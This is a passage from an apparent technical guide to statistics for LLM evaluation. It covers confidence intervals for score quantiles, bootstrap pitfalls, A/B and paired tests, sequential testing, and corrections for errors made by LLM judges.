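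With fewer than 1/p answers, the expected number below the p-quantile is less than one, and Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that the sample quantile can then be very inaccurate. Estimating a quantile beyond the observed scores requires assumptions about the shape of the tail.

### When the bootstrap fails

Many evaluators use the bootstrap by default because it works the same way for almost any statistic. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes the basic version. The evaluator draws n scores with replacement from the n observed scores, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this about 10,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results.

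Bootstrapping is harmless but unnecessary for a single quantile well away from the extremes. Each resample's quantile is one of the original scores, or lies between two of them. Schultzberg and Ankargren studied a version of the bootstrap in which the resample size varies slightly. They found that the position of the selected score in the sorted original sample closely follows a binomial distribution, and that using this distribution gives exactly the order-statistic interval. They have not proved that the match becomes exact in large samples, but their simulations support it. At Spotify they use the method for differences between two groups, where the simple counting argument no longer applies.

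The bootstrap is unreliable when the quantile is close to the edge of the sample. Suppose an evaluator has 100 answers and uses the lowest score to estimate the 1% quantile. About 63% of resamples contain that score and so give the same estimate again. The bootstrap's 95% interval runs from the lowest score to the 4th lowest. It can never extend below the lowest score, although the true quantile is below that score 37% of the time. The interval contains the true quantile only about 62% of the time. More resamples would not help, because they all reuse the same 100 scores.

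In practice, whether the ordinary bootstrap suits an extreme quantile depends on np, not on p alone. Chernozhukov and colleagues, citing a 1981 result by Bickel and Freedman, state that the bootstrap is inconsistent for extremal quantiles, meaning that its errors do not vanish as the sample grows. Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020), in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, prove that it is asymptotically valid for high quantiles and report that it performed better overall than the standard large-sample method in simulations. Both can be right because the negative result concerns quantiles with only a handful of observations beyond them, however large the sample. A fixed 1% quantile has more observations beyond it as answers accumulate, with np rising from 1 at 100 answers to 100 at 10,000.

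Small samples cause problems even for means. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals for means were overconfident in almost every case. One smoothed variant reached its stated coverage on graded scores, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew. Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. For an extreme quantile, even 100 items are too few for any distribution-free method.

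### Ties and pass-or-fail scores

So far the scores have been continuous, but LLM judges usually return whole numbers and often repeat them. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), twelve judge models rated the answers in each pair separately. The paper's agreement figures imply that the judges gave both answers the same rating 43% to 69% of the time on a 1–5 scale, and 23% to 48% of the time on a 1–10 scale.

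The simple order-statistic interval keeps its coverage when scores are tied, as long as it includes its endpoints. Its coverage is then usually higher than the stated 95%. Howard and Ramdas's guarantees also hold with ties, because they require only that the scores have an order. If the 5th and 18th lowest of 1,000 scores are both 80, the interval is the single value 80, which is valid.

The variance formula no longer applies, because the distribution function jumps at each grade and the density f(q) doesn't exist. The estimate can also stay unstable however many answers the evaluator collects. Suppose exactly 5% of a model's answers receive a grade of 3 or lower and the rest receive 4 or 5. The sample 5% quantile will be 3 in about half of all samples and 4 in the other half, whether the sample has a thousand answers or a million. If the share isn't exactly 5%, the estimate settles on one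 grade as the sample grows. A large change in the ratings can leave the quantile unchanged, as in Hirata and colleagues' example, but a fall from 5.1% to 4.9% in the share graded 3 or lower would move the 5% quantile by a whole grade.

One remedy is the mid-quantile, which *Mid-quantile regression for discrete responses* (2019) credits to Parzen. It places each grade at the share of answers graded below it plus half the share that received it, then joins these points with straight lines. If 2% of answers get a 1 and 6% get a 2, those grades are placed at 1% and 5%, and the 3% mid-quantile is 1.5. In large samples, the estimated mid-quantile is approximately normally distributed, even for discrete scores. But it can be a grade that no answer received, such as 1.5, which makes it harder to explain than an ordinary quantile.

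The standard bootstrap also fails for quantiles of discrete data. *SILENT* (2025), a paper on detecting information leaks in the running times of software, combines mid-quantiles with smaller resamples of about n^(2/3) observations. With 1,000 answers, each resample would have 100, on average only one of them from the worst 1%, so this fix for ties can bring back the problem of estimating extreme quantiles from too few answers.

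Another approach is to get finer scores from the judge. Girrbach and colleagues average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. An answer that the judge would rate 7 or 8 with equal probability gets 7.5. For most judges, these averages matched or beat ordinary ratings at picking the better answer of a pair, which suggests that the extra detail carries some information about quality. The method failed for Prometheus, a model trained for judging, which did not follow the new instructions. Averaging also pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, so a low quantile of averaged scores is not directly comparable with a low quantile of single ratings.

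In the limiting case of pass-or-fail scores, where a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, every quantile is either 0 or 1. The 5% quantile is 0 for a model that fails 6% of the time and for one that fails 60% of the time. The failure rate is more informative, and an interval for it is easy to compute. For small samples, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. For 3 failures in 100 answers, it runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, while the sample 5% quantile is 1.

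Estimates of failure rates and quantiles use the same counts. The 1% quantile is at or below a score x exactly when at least 1% of answers score at or below x. If none of 299 independent answers fails, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For the same reason, the lowest of the 299 scores is a 95% lower bound on the 1% quantile.

### The same mathematics at both ends

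Everything above applies equally to high quantiles. Reversing the sign of every score turns the worst answer into the best and the 1% quantile into the 99% quantile:

Q₋ₛ(1 − p) = −Qₛ(p)

for continuous scores, where the subscript shows whose quantile it is. With 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for the 99% quantile runs from the 18th highest score to the 5th highest. The highest score is a 95% upper bound on the 99% quantile only from 299 answers. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives an interval for the 90% quantile of 100 observations that runs from the 85th to the 97th in increasing order, with 95.2% confidence. Counting from the other end gives the 4th to the 16th lowest for the 10% quantile, with the same confidence.

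Some formulas seem to break this symmetry. Lehmann and Paromau find that an approximate version of the order-statistic interval needs at least 563 results for the 1% quantile but only 381 for the 99% quantile. This is because positions in a sorted list start at 1 rather than 0. Reversing the signs of the results before calculating removes the disadvantage at the low end.

A model's high and low quantiles can still differ in precision, because its scores may be denser at one end than at the other. When a judge gives many answers full marks, as the Qwen judges in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* tended to do, the high quantile hardly varies between samples, but it is nearly useless for comparing models because it equals the top of the scale for any reasonably good one. The low quantile from the same judge varies more but can still distinguish models.

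Sampling theory therefore gives no reason to trust a high quantile as a measure of best-case capability any more or less than a low quantile as a measure of worst-case safety. Whether one measure is sounder than the other depends on what the judge rewards, which prompts the evaluator chose and what users do with the model.

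## Testing whether two models differ at a quantile

In an A/B comparison at a quantile, the evaluator estimates the same quantile for two models and tests whether the gap is larger than sampling error could explain. If the answers are independent, this takes only one more step than estimating a quantile for one model. It gets harder when both models answer the same prompts, when each prompt has several answers, or when the evaluator checks the results before all the data are in.

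### Offline and online comparisons

In an offline comparison, both models answer the same prompts and one judge scores all the answers. The evaluator controls the prompt distribution and can compare the models on each prompt. In an online comparison, a company randomly assigns users to one model or the other and scores their conversations. The prompts come from real users, but each user sees only one model. Users may also change what they ask. If they trust a better model with harder questions, its low quantile can fall for that reason alone. That drop is a real effect of switching models, but it doesn't mean the new model is worse on any given prompt.

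An online evaluator can gain some precision by using what the company knew about its users before the experiment. Byambadalai, Oka and Yasui (2024), in *Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, train a model to predict from such information the chance that an outcome will fall at or below a score x. Their estimate for each group is

F̂(x) = group average of (1 if S ≤ x, otherwise 0, minus the predicted chance) + overall average of the predicted chance

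If one group happens to have more users with difficult questions, the predictions correct for it. Each prediction comes from a model trained on other users. Because users are assigned to groups at random, the prediction terms cancel on average, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

### A test with 1,000 answers from each model

When the two samples are independent, the variances of the two estimated quantiles add:

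SE(D̂(p)) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Here SE is the standard error and D̂(p) is the estimated quantile difference. For the invented models A and B with 1,000 answers each, the standard errors at the 5% quantile are 0.33 and 0.80, which combine to 0.87. The table shows the results an evaluator would typically get.

| | B minus A | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +2.0 | 0.41 | +1.2 to +2.8 |
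| 1% quantile | −14.3 | 1.53 | −17.3 to −11.3 |
| 5% quantile | −9.5 | 0.87 | −11.2 to −7.8 |
| Median | +2.0 | 0.52 | +1.0 to +3.0 |
| 95% quantile | +13.5 | 0.87 | +11.8 to +15.2 |

The data show clearly that B is better on average and that A is better at the 5% quantile.

Most of the uncertainty at the 5% quantile comes from B, whose low scores are further apart. If the evaluator can collect 2,000 answers in total, taking about 600 from A and 1,400 from B would reduce the standard error from 0.87 to 0.80.

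### When both models answer the same prompts

Suppose one model scores 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts, and another scores 2, 3 and 1 on the same prompts. Both models have the same three scores, so the quantile difference is zero at every share, including the median. But the second model scored one point higher on two prompts and two points lower on the third, so the median of the per-prompt differences is +1.

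The two quantities can be far apart in the tail. If A's and B's scores on the same prompt are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the 5% quantile of the prompt-by-prompt differences, B minus A, is −15.2. With no correlation, it is −19.4. The difference between the two models' 5% quantiles is −9.5 in both cases, because it depends only on each model's own score distribution.

The two quantities agree if the ranks match perfectly, so that the prompt on which A does worst is also B's worst, and so on up the distribution, and if the difference also rises with the share. Athey and Imbens state only the first condition. With perfectly matched ranks, the 5% quantile of B minus A would be −9.5, the same as the difference between the two models' 5% quantiles. But the 5% quantile of A minus B would be −13.5 rather than 9.5, because A loses most to B on the prompts where both do best.

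Athey and Imbens point out that when each person in an experiment receives only one treatment, no amount of data is enough to determine the quantiles of the individual differences. An offline comparison avoids this problem because both models can answer every prompt. The difference between a single pair of answers still reflects both luck and any lasting difference between the models, so the evaluator needs several answers from each model to separate the two. Prompt-by-prompt differences matter to a company replacing a model its customers already rely on, because an improvement for one customer does not help another whose daily request stops working. They also matter to anyone who wants to send each prompt to whichever model handles it better. As noted earlier, they are irrelevant to choosing one model for everybody.

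Pairing can still make the quantile difference more precise. If some prompts are hard for both models, a sample with too many of them lowers both estimates, and part of the error cancels. When the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in means falls from 0.41 to 0.33, but at the 5% quantile it falls only from 0.87 to 0.80. The reduction at the quantile depends on how often both models give one of their own worst 5% of answers on the same prompt. For jointly normal scores with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between one model giving such an answer and the other giving one is only 0.20.

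The gain from pairing can be much larger for pass-or-fail scores when the two models are close relatives. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a more efficient way of running a model, such as storing its numbers with fewer bits, has made it less accurate. The method, a one-sided version of McNemar's test from 1947, uses only the prompts on which the two versions disagree. Suppose b prompts went from pass to fail and c went from fail to pass. If accuracy has not changed, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. In a typical case, where both versions are right about half the time and disagree on 10% of prompts, ignoring the pairing would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large. With the pairing, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

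Using a fixed score as a cutoff turns graded scores into passes and failures, so the same test works in the tail. Suppose that on 1,000 shared prompts, the old model scores 60 or below on 20 and the new one on 32, with 15 prompts in common. Then only the old model fails on 5 prompts, and only the new one fails on 17. The chance of at least 17 heads in 22 tosses of a fair coin is 0.8%. A test that ignored the pairing would give 4.6%, which is much weaker evidence.

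Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping prompts on which the two versions are unlikely to disagree. Doing so cut MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by almost half while keeping most of the disagreements. This is a sensible way to shorten the test, but it changes the prompt distribution, so quantiles computed on the remaining prompts no longer describe the original set.

### Many answers to the same prompt

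Repeated answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than an answer to a new prompt would. If n prompts have m answers each, and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, the answers are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 prompts, 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, and 10,000 answers carry the information of about 950. Even unlimited answers to the same 500 prompts would be worth only 1,000.

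For a mean, ρ is the correlation between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, while for a quantile it is the correlation between the events that each score falls at or below the quantile. If the scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the events at the 5% quantile is about 0.20, and the 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. In the earlier example, where a model fails half the time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, the failures have a within-prompt correlation of about 0.5, so the answers are again equivalent to only 950. Dependence therefore reduces the effective sample size most when a few prompts cause most of the failures.

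If 10,000 answers give only as much information as 950 independent ones, an evaluator who treats them all as independent will report intervals less than a third as wide as they should be. Under the same assumption, a test meant to be wrong 5% of the time would detect a difference between two identical models about 55% of the time if they answered separate sets of prompts.

The simplest remedy is to bootstrap prompts instead of answers. Each resample draws 500 prompts and includes every answer that both models gave to each one. Because all the answers to a prompt stay together, the method accounts for both the dependence and the pairing. It needs enough prompts in the tail, however. If the worst 100 answers all come from five prompts, the bootstrap for the 1% quantile is as unreliable as it would be with five independent answers in the tail.

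### Solutions from LinkedIn and Snap

Technology companies have the same problem because each user contributes many measurements, and these aren't independent. Someone with an old phone and a poor connection, for example, will see most pages load slowly. Liu and colleagues found that the standard formula for independent data underestimated the standard deviation of LinkedIn's quantiles by a median of 74%. An error of that size raises the false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to 61%.

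Resampling whole users gave LinkedIn valid results but took days, so Liu and colleagues derived a formula. For user i, let Pᵢ be the number of page loads and Jᵢ the number that took no longer than the quantile. With N users who average P̄ page loads each, their formula can be written as

Var(Q̂(p)) ≈ Var(Jᵢ − pPᵢ) / (N P̄² f(q)²)

where f(q) is again the density at the quantile. A typical user has about pPᵢ loads at or below the quantile. Someone whose pages are consistently slow has far fewer, and this variation between users captures the dependence. To apply the formula to language models, we can replace users with prompts and page loads with answers. It runs more than 500 times faster than the bootstrap, which matters for LinkedIn's 300 billion rows of data a day but hardly for 10,000 answers.

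The formula still requires an estimate of the density, and the p-value can depend heavily on how that estimate is made. *CONQ* (Wang and Zhang, 2020), a paper from Snap, describes an experiment in which the median time to open a section of the Snapchat app fell from 912.0 to 908.2. The p-value, meaning the chance of a difference at least this large if the change being tested had no effect, was about 10⁻³⁴ with the narrowest smoothing of the data, and 0.0125, 0.049 or 0.352 with wider smoothing.

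Their own method avoids estimating the density. They divide users at random into 100 buckets, keeping each user's data together, and resample the buckets 200 times to estimate how much the share of measurements at or below a given value varies. They then convert the uncertainty in that share into an interval for the quantile by reading values off the sorted data, an idea they credit to Woodruff (1952). For example, if 10,000 answers carry as much information as 950 independent ones, the share at or below the 5% quantile has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the quantile then runs from the 3.6% sample quantile to the 6.4% one. Treating all 10,000 answers as independent would give a narrower interval, from the 4.6% sample quantile to the 5.4% one. An evaluator with a few hundred prompts can skip the buckets and resample the prompts directly.

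Wang and Zhang compute the effect at every percentile from the 20th to the 99th. In one experiment, a change made the app slower between roughly the 20th and 80th percentiles but faster above the 90th, where the longest delays are. Separating the results by device suggested that this happened because delays had grown mainly on high-end phones and shrunk mainly on low-end ones. When two language models' quantile curves cross, it's worth comparing the models separately on each kind of prompt to see whether different kinds account for the differences at the two ends.

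They also ran their method on A/A tests, in which both groups receive the same version, so any difference it finds is a false alarm. They made 810 comparisons at each of 16 percentiles and corrected for the number of comparisons. Their strictest setting produced no false alarms up to the 80th percentile, one at the 85th and two at the 95th. A looser setting produced eight at the 95th. The method seems slightly less reliable at high percentiles, though these counts are small. Evaluators of language models can run the same check with little effort by comparing two sets of answers from one model.

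### Checking the results before the end

All the intervals so far assume a sample size chosen in advance. If an evaluator instead runs a 5% test at equally spaced points as normally distributed data come in, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

Howard and Ramdas solve this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that contain the true quantile at every sample size simultaneously with a stated probability. The evaluator can look after every answer and stop for any reason. After t independent answers, the interval for Q(p) runs from the sample quantile at p − f to the sample quantile at p + f, where

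f = 1.5 √(p(1 − p)ℓ) + 0.8ℓ

ℓ = (1.4 log log(2.1t) + log(10/α)) / t

The logarithms are natural, and α is the allowed error, such as 0.05. The log log term accounts for unlimited looks at the data. It grows so slowly that it hardly matters, rising from 2.0 at 1,000 answers to 2.3 at 10,000.

In the far tail, this interval is much wider than one for a sample size fixed in advance. For the 1% quantile after 1,000 answers, f is 2.0 percentage points. Since 1% minus 2% is negative, the interval has no lower limit, and its upper limit is the 3% sample quantile. It first has a lower limit after about 3,050 answers, compared with 299 for a fixed-sample interval. After 10,000 answers, it runs from about the 0.5% sample quantile to the 1.5% sample quantile, which for model B typically means scores from 41 to 46. A fixed-sample interval would be less than half as wide.

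A large difference at a less extreme quantile can still be detected early. After 1,000 answers from each of A and B, we can compute a confidence sequence with a 2.5% error rate for each model's 5% quantile. The limits would typically put A ahead by at least 3 points. The fixed-sample interval puts A ahead by at least 7.8 points, but it is valid only if nobody has looked at the results before.

Howard and Ramdas also give a second version of the confidence sequence, which needs numerical software but is usually narrower at practical sample sizes. For A/B tests, they give a method that combines the evidence from both models instead of comparing two separate intervals. To test whether both models' p-quantiles equal some score x, it treats each answer as a coin flip that lands at or below x with probability p, and in effect bets against that assumption. If both quantiles do equal x, the chance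 that the combined winnings ever reach 20 times the stake is at most 5%. The test declares a difference once the combined winnings have passed that level for every possible x. In most of their simulations, this took about 25% fewer samples than waiting for the separate intervals to stop overlapping. The advantage shrank at extreme quantiles and disappeared in one case, so the method may not help much at the 1% or 5% quantile.

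### Cutpoint differences for coarse ratings

On a 1–5 scale, a quantile difference can only be a whole number of grades. In the earlier example from Hirata and colleagues, the share rated 1 falls from 20% to 10% while the median stays at 3. The difference is also zero at the 5% quantile, where both systems get a 1, but it is at least one grade at the 15% quantile. The same improvement can therefore look like no change or a large one, depending on which quantile the evaluator chooses.

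A cutpoint difference avoids this problem. With independent answers, its standard error at a score x is

√(F_A(x)(1 − F_A(x))/n + F_B(x)(1 − F_B(x))/n)

for n answers from each system. About 200 ratings per system give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% with a two-sided 5% test. The formula needs no density, and ties cause no difficulty. Relabelling the grades also changes nothing as long as they stay in the same order. Byambadalai and colleagues go further and call the quantile effect well defined only for continuous outcomes. The definition used here always gives an answer, but on a coarse scale the answer can be misleading.

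A cutpoint difference is also useful on a 0–100 scale when a particular score has a practical meaning. In the invented example, the share of answers scoring 60 or below is 13.6 percentage points higher for B than for A, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points for 1,000 answers each. That may be easier to explain to decision-makers than a 9.5-point gap at the 5% quantile.

### Testing several quantiles or cutpoints

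Examining several quantiles and reporting the most striking one raises the chance of a false alarm, just as looking at the data repeatedly does. If two models are identical and an evaluator tests the 1%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 99% quantiles, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than one in five. The tests share data, but this reduces the chance very little because the estimates at distant quantiles are almost independent.

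Hirata and colleagues compared Mistral-7B-Instruct with the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, picking one model's answer at random for each of 695 prompts. They combined automatic scores with human ratings of 200 answers. Switching to Mixtral changed the shares of answers rated at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 by +2.5, +1.2, −5.8 and −5.2 percentage points, with standard errors between 4.2 and 6.8. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. But someone who chose the cutpoint after seeing these results could report either that Mixtral produces more answers with the lowest rating or that it produces fewer answers rated 3 or lower.

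For a few comparisons, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the allowed error rate among them. Testing five comparisons at 1% each keeps the overall error rate below 5% and makes the intervals about 30% wider. All the differences in the table for A and B would still be significant after this correction.

Hirata and colleagues instead compute a simultaneous band, a set of intervals with a 95% probability of all containing their true differences. They first calculate how much each answer raises or lowers the estimate at every cutpoint. They then give each answer a random plus or minus sign, the same one at all cutpoints, and record the largest resulting deviation across cutpoints, measured in standard errors. After many repetitions, they replace the usual 1.96 with the 95th percentile of these largest deviations. In their simulations with five grades, the band was 1.26 times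 as wide as separate intervals and contained all four true differences 95.1% of the time. Bonferroni's correction for four comparisons gives a factor of 1.27, so the band was only slightly narrower. The advantage is larger with many neighbouring cutpoints, because their estimates tend to move together.

A band over every quantile lets the evaluator choose any of them after seeing the data. With 1,000 answers, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band, the standard one for a fixed sample, has a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points in the share of answers at or below a given score. Howard and Ramdas's basic band, which remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results, has a margin of almost 9 points. Both bands have the same margin in the tail as at the median, which is more than 1 point, so neither gives a lower limit for the 1% quantile. Howard and Ramdas have anotherband that is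 narrower in the tails, but choosing one low quantile in advance is still much more efficient.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

The evaluator can avoid most of these problems by writing down the rule for choosing a model before collecting any answers. Suppose A is in use and B is the candidate. One reasonable rule is to switch only if B is better on average and its 5% quantile is not lower by more than a margin m:

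mean difference − 1.645 × SE > 0

D̂(0.05) − 1.645 × SE > −m

Each condition is a one-sided 5% test that uses the standard error of its own estimate. The tests need no correction for multiple testing because B has to pass both. If B actually fails either requirement, the chance of switching to it by mistake is at most about 5%. That limit would not hold if B only had to pass one of the tests.

With a margin of 2 points, B passes the first test because its average advantage is at least 1.3 points. It fails the second because the lower limit of the difference at the 5% quantile is −10.9, so A stays in use. Someone who draws many answers and keeps only the best could reasonably write a different rule that mainly requires a gain at the 95% quantile. Statistics can't determine which rule to use, but writing one down first prevents the evaluator from picking whichever favours the preferred model.

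The number of answers needed also depends on the margin. Suppose a candidate's true 5% quantile equals the current model's, and the evaluator wants the candidate to have an 80% chance of passing the second test with a margin of 2. This takes about 350 independent answers from each model if both models' scores are as consistent as A's, and about 2,000 from each if they vary as much as B's. With B's variation, the same margin at the 1% quantile takes about 6,200 from each. With too few answers, the test tends to reject good candidates, which is the safer mistake when the current model is acceptable.

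On a coarse scale, the second condition can limit the increase in the share of answers at or below a stated grade, for example to one percentage point. An evaluator who may want to stop early can use Howard and Ramdas's one-sided test to compare the quantile difference with the margin after every answer. The test of the mean must then also be sequential, because stopping early would otherwise increase its error rate.

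## Correcting for an LLM judge that errs

The tests in the previous section compare judge scores, so they can be statistically sound even when the judge is wrong. Random errors don't change a model's average score, but they push its low quantiles down and its high quantiles up. Systematic errors can favour one model over another. Human ratings of a subsample can correct both kinds of error, but the correction is weakest in the tails because a random subsample contains few answers from them.

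### How judge noise stretches both tails

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge adds an independent random error with standard deviation 0.5. The variances add, so the judged scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.118. The judged 1% and 99% quantiles are therefore −2.60 and 2.60, while the true ones are −2.33 and 2.33.

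Noise also changes which answers are in the tail. In this example, only about 53% of the answers in the judge's lowest hundredth belong to the true lowest hundredth. The rest are better answers that the judge scored too low. Answers in the judge's lowest hundredth have an average score of −2.98 but an average true quality of −2.38, while the true worst hundredth average −2.67. Someone who reads only the lowest-scored answers will therefore see failures that are, on average, milder than the model's real worst, even though the judge's scores make the tail look worse than it is.

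The judged scores of two equally good models will differ at the tails if the judge is noisier on one of them. Suppose both models' true scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, but the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on the first model and 6 on the second, perhaps because the second writes in a less familiar style. The judged 1% quantiles are then 57.5 and 51.8. At the 99% quantile, the second model scores higher by the same amount, so it looks both riskier and more capable.

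In principle, judge noise could account for all of the difference in spread between the invented models A and B. If the judge scored A perfectly but made errors with a standard deviation of 10.9 on B, B's true standard deviation would be 5, the same as A's. B would then be 2 points better at every quantile. Such a large difference in noise is unlikely, but we can't rule it out from judge scores alone.

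Some of the noise comes from randomness in the judge's output, and averaging repeated scores reduces it. Girrbach and colleagues had twelve judges score answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each. The most consistent judges gave an answer its most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the average of eight scores on a ten-point scale was typically within half a point of the average of 64 scores.

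Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove errors the judge makes every time. If such errors account for half of the error variance in the first example, averaging ten scores moves the judged 1% quantile only from −2.60 to −2.48. These errors can be common on hard material. Even with 64 scores per solution, the two Qwen judges in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* rated 53% of the wrong solutions above the average for their problem. The paper also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had rated above average but a second scoring method had rated below average. About 71% of them left out steps that a reader would need to check the argument. A judge that overlooks such gaps would miss failures by a model that writes polished but incomplete answers.

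### Crowded scores, changing scales and different languages

Judges often give high scores, which leaves less of the scale for distinguishing answers. Qwen2.5-70B and Selene-1, two of the judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested, gave even the worse answers in each pair an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10. A finer scale separates more answers but also adds mistakes. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B rated the better answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and strictly lower in 7.4%. On a 1–10 scale, the figures rose to 61.2% and 11.7%.

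Crowding near the top of the scale affects low quantiles too, because it hides failures that the judge doesn't detect. The Qwen judges that scored almost everything close to 10 also gave many wrong solutions scores that high, so their low tails contained only the errors they had detected.

The judge's scores also depend on the numerical range it is given. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen ranges, then converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale. On the 0–5 range, the judge gave the top score in 78.9% of cases. Across the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. The average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 97.4 on the 0–5 range to 89.9 on a range from 0.74 to 1.48.

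On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, switching between two ordinary ranges, from 0–5 to 0–100, also had a large effect. The average fell by only 0.7 points, but 12.6% of the scores moved by more than 20 points. That many changes could replace every answer below the 5% quantile, so low quantiles from the two ranges are not comparable, even when the averages agree.

Judges differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the scoring range. On mathematics and science questions, switching from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Kim and colleagues found that telling the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer reduced these shifts. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics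 problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard.

Language is another source of systematic error. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic evaluators professional translations of the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The four LLM judges' average ratings differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a 1–5 scale. Hindi and Hebrew versions scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish versions scored near the bottom. For reward models, which are trained to output a quality score, the share of answers above a single cutoff differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

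Testing whether the judge picks the better of two answers, which is the usual check, did not reveal this problem. Accuracy was generally above 90%, because a shift that affects both answers' scores leaves their order unchanged. A fixed failure cutoff would still let through more bad answers in Hindi than in English. If one of two models tended to reply in English to Hindi prompts, it could look worse for that reason alone.

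### False alarms among rare failures

Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers are failures, and the judge flags 90% of the failures but also 1% of the acceptable answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable answers. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged answers, about 8%, are failures.

The judged failure rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true rate. If flagged answers score 10 and all others score 80, the judged 1% quantile is 10 when it should be 80. The judge's errors also distort comparisons between models. A second model with half as many real failures would have a judged rate of 1.04%, barely lower than the first. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 1.2% on that model, its judged rate would be 1.24%, and the safer model would look worse.

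When the judge's error rates are known, a formula from 1978 by Rogan and Gladen recovers the true rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe its use with LLM judges. In terms of failures, it is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the correct failure rate. But a small error in the false-alarm rate makes the result very inaccurate. Using 0.9% instead of 1% would give a failure rate of 0.21%, and using 1.1% would give a negative number. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 38,000 acceptable answers.

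Measuring the judge's error rates on one model and using them for both saves labour, but it can make the estimated difference between the models less accurate than the uncorrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen formula with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

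This judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. It accepted the right ones only 9 percentage points more often than the wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen's answers. The formula divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any mismatch between the models. When Fiedler instead corrected each model with its own human-labelled answers, using a method described below, Gemma correctly came out ahead, but its lead of 14.9 points was still three times too large.

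These results concern overall accuracy, but the share of answers at or below a cutoff is also a proportion. The problem is likely to be worse in the tail, where there are fewer failures from which to estimate the judge's error rates. Each model should therefore have its own human-rated subsample, and the evaluator should report the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate for each model.

### Prediction-powered inference for a quantile

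Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's results directly, without first estimating its error rates. The judge scores every answer, and people score a random subsample on the same scale. Write J for the judge's score of an answer and H for its human rating. The corrected share of answers at or below a score x is

F̂(x) = (share of all answers with J ≤ x) + (share of rated answers with H ≤ x) − (share of rated answers with J ≤ x)

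The last two terms measure the judge's error at x, using answers that both have scored. The evaluator repeats this calculation for every score x. The corrected quantile is the smallest x for which F̂(x) is at least p.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 answers, of which people rated 500:

| Score x | Judge, all answers | Judge, rated answers | People, rated answers | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
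| 50 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 55 | 5.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 60 | 8.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 65 | 13.0% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 10.4% |

The correction raises the 5% quantile of the judge's scores from 55 to 60. The method needs no model of the judge's noise because it compares whole distributions. If random errors have stretched the tails of the judge's scores, the judge will put too many of the rated answers below a low cutoff, and the correction removes the excess.

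To get a 95% confidence interval for the quantile, the evaluator can keep every score x whose corrected share is within 1.96 standard errors of p. The corrected curve may dip in places because it includes a subtraction, but this doesn't affect the quantile estimate, which depends only on where the curve first reaches p.

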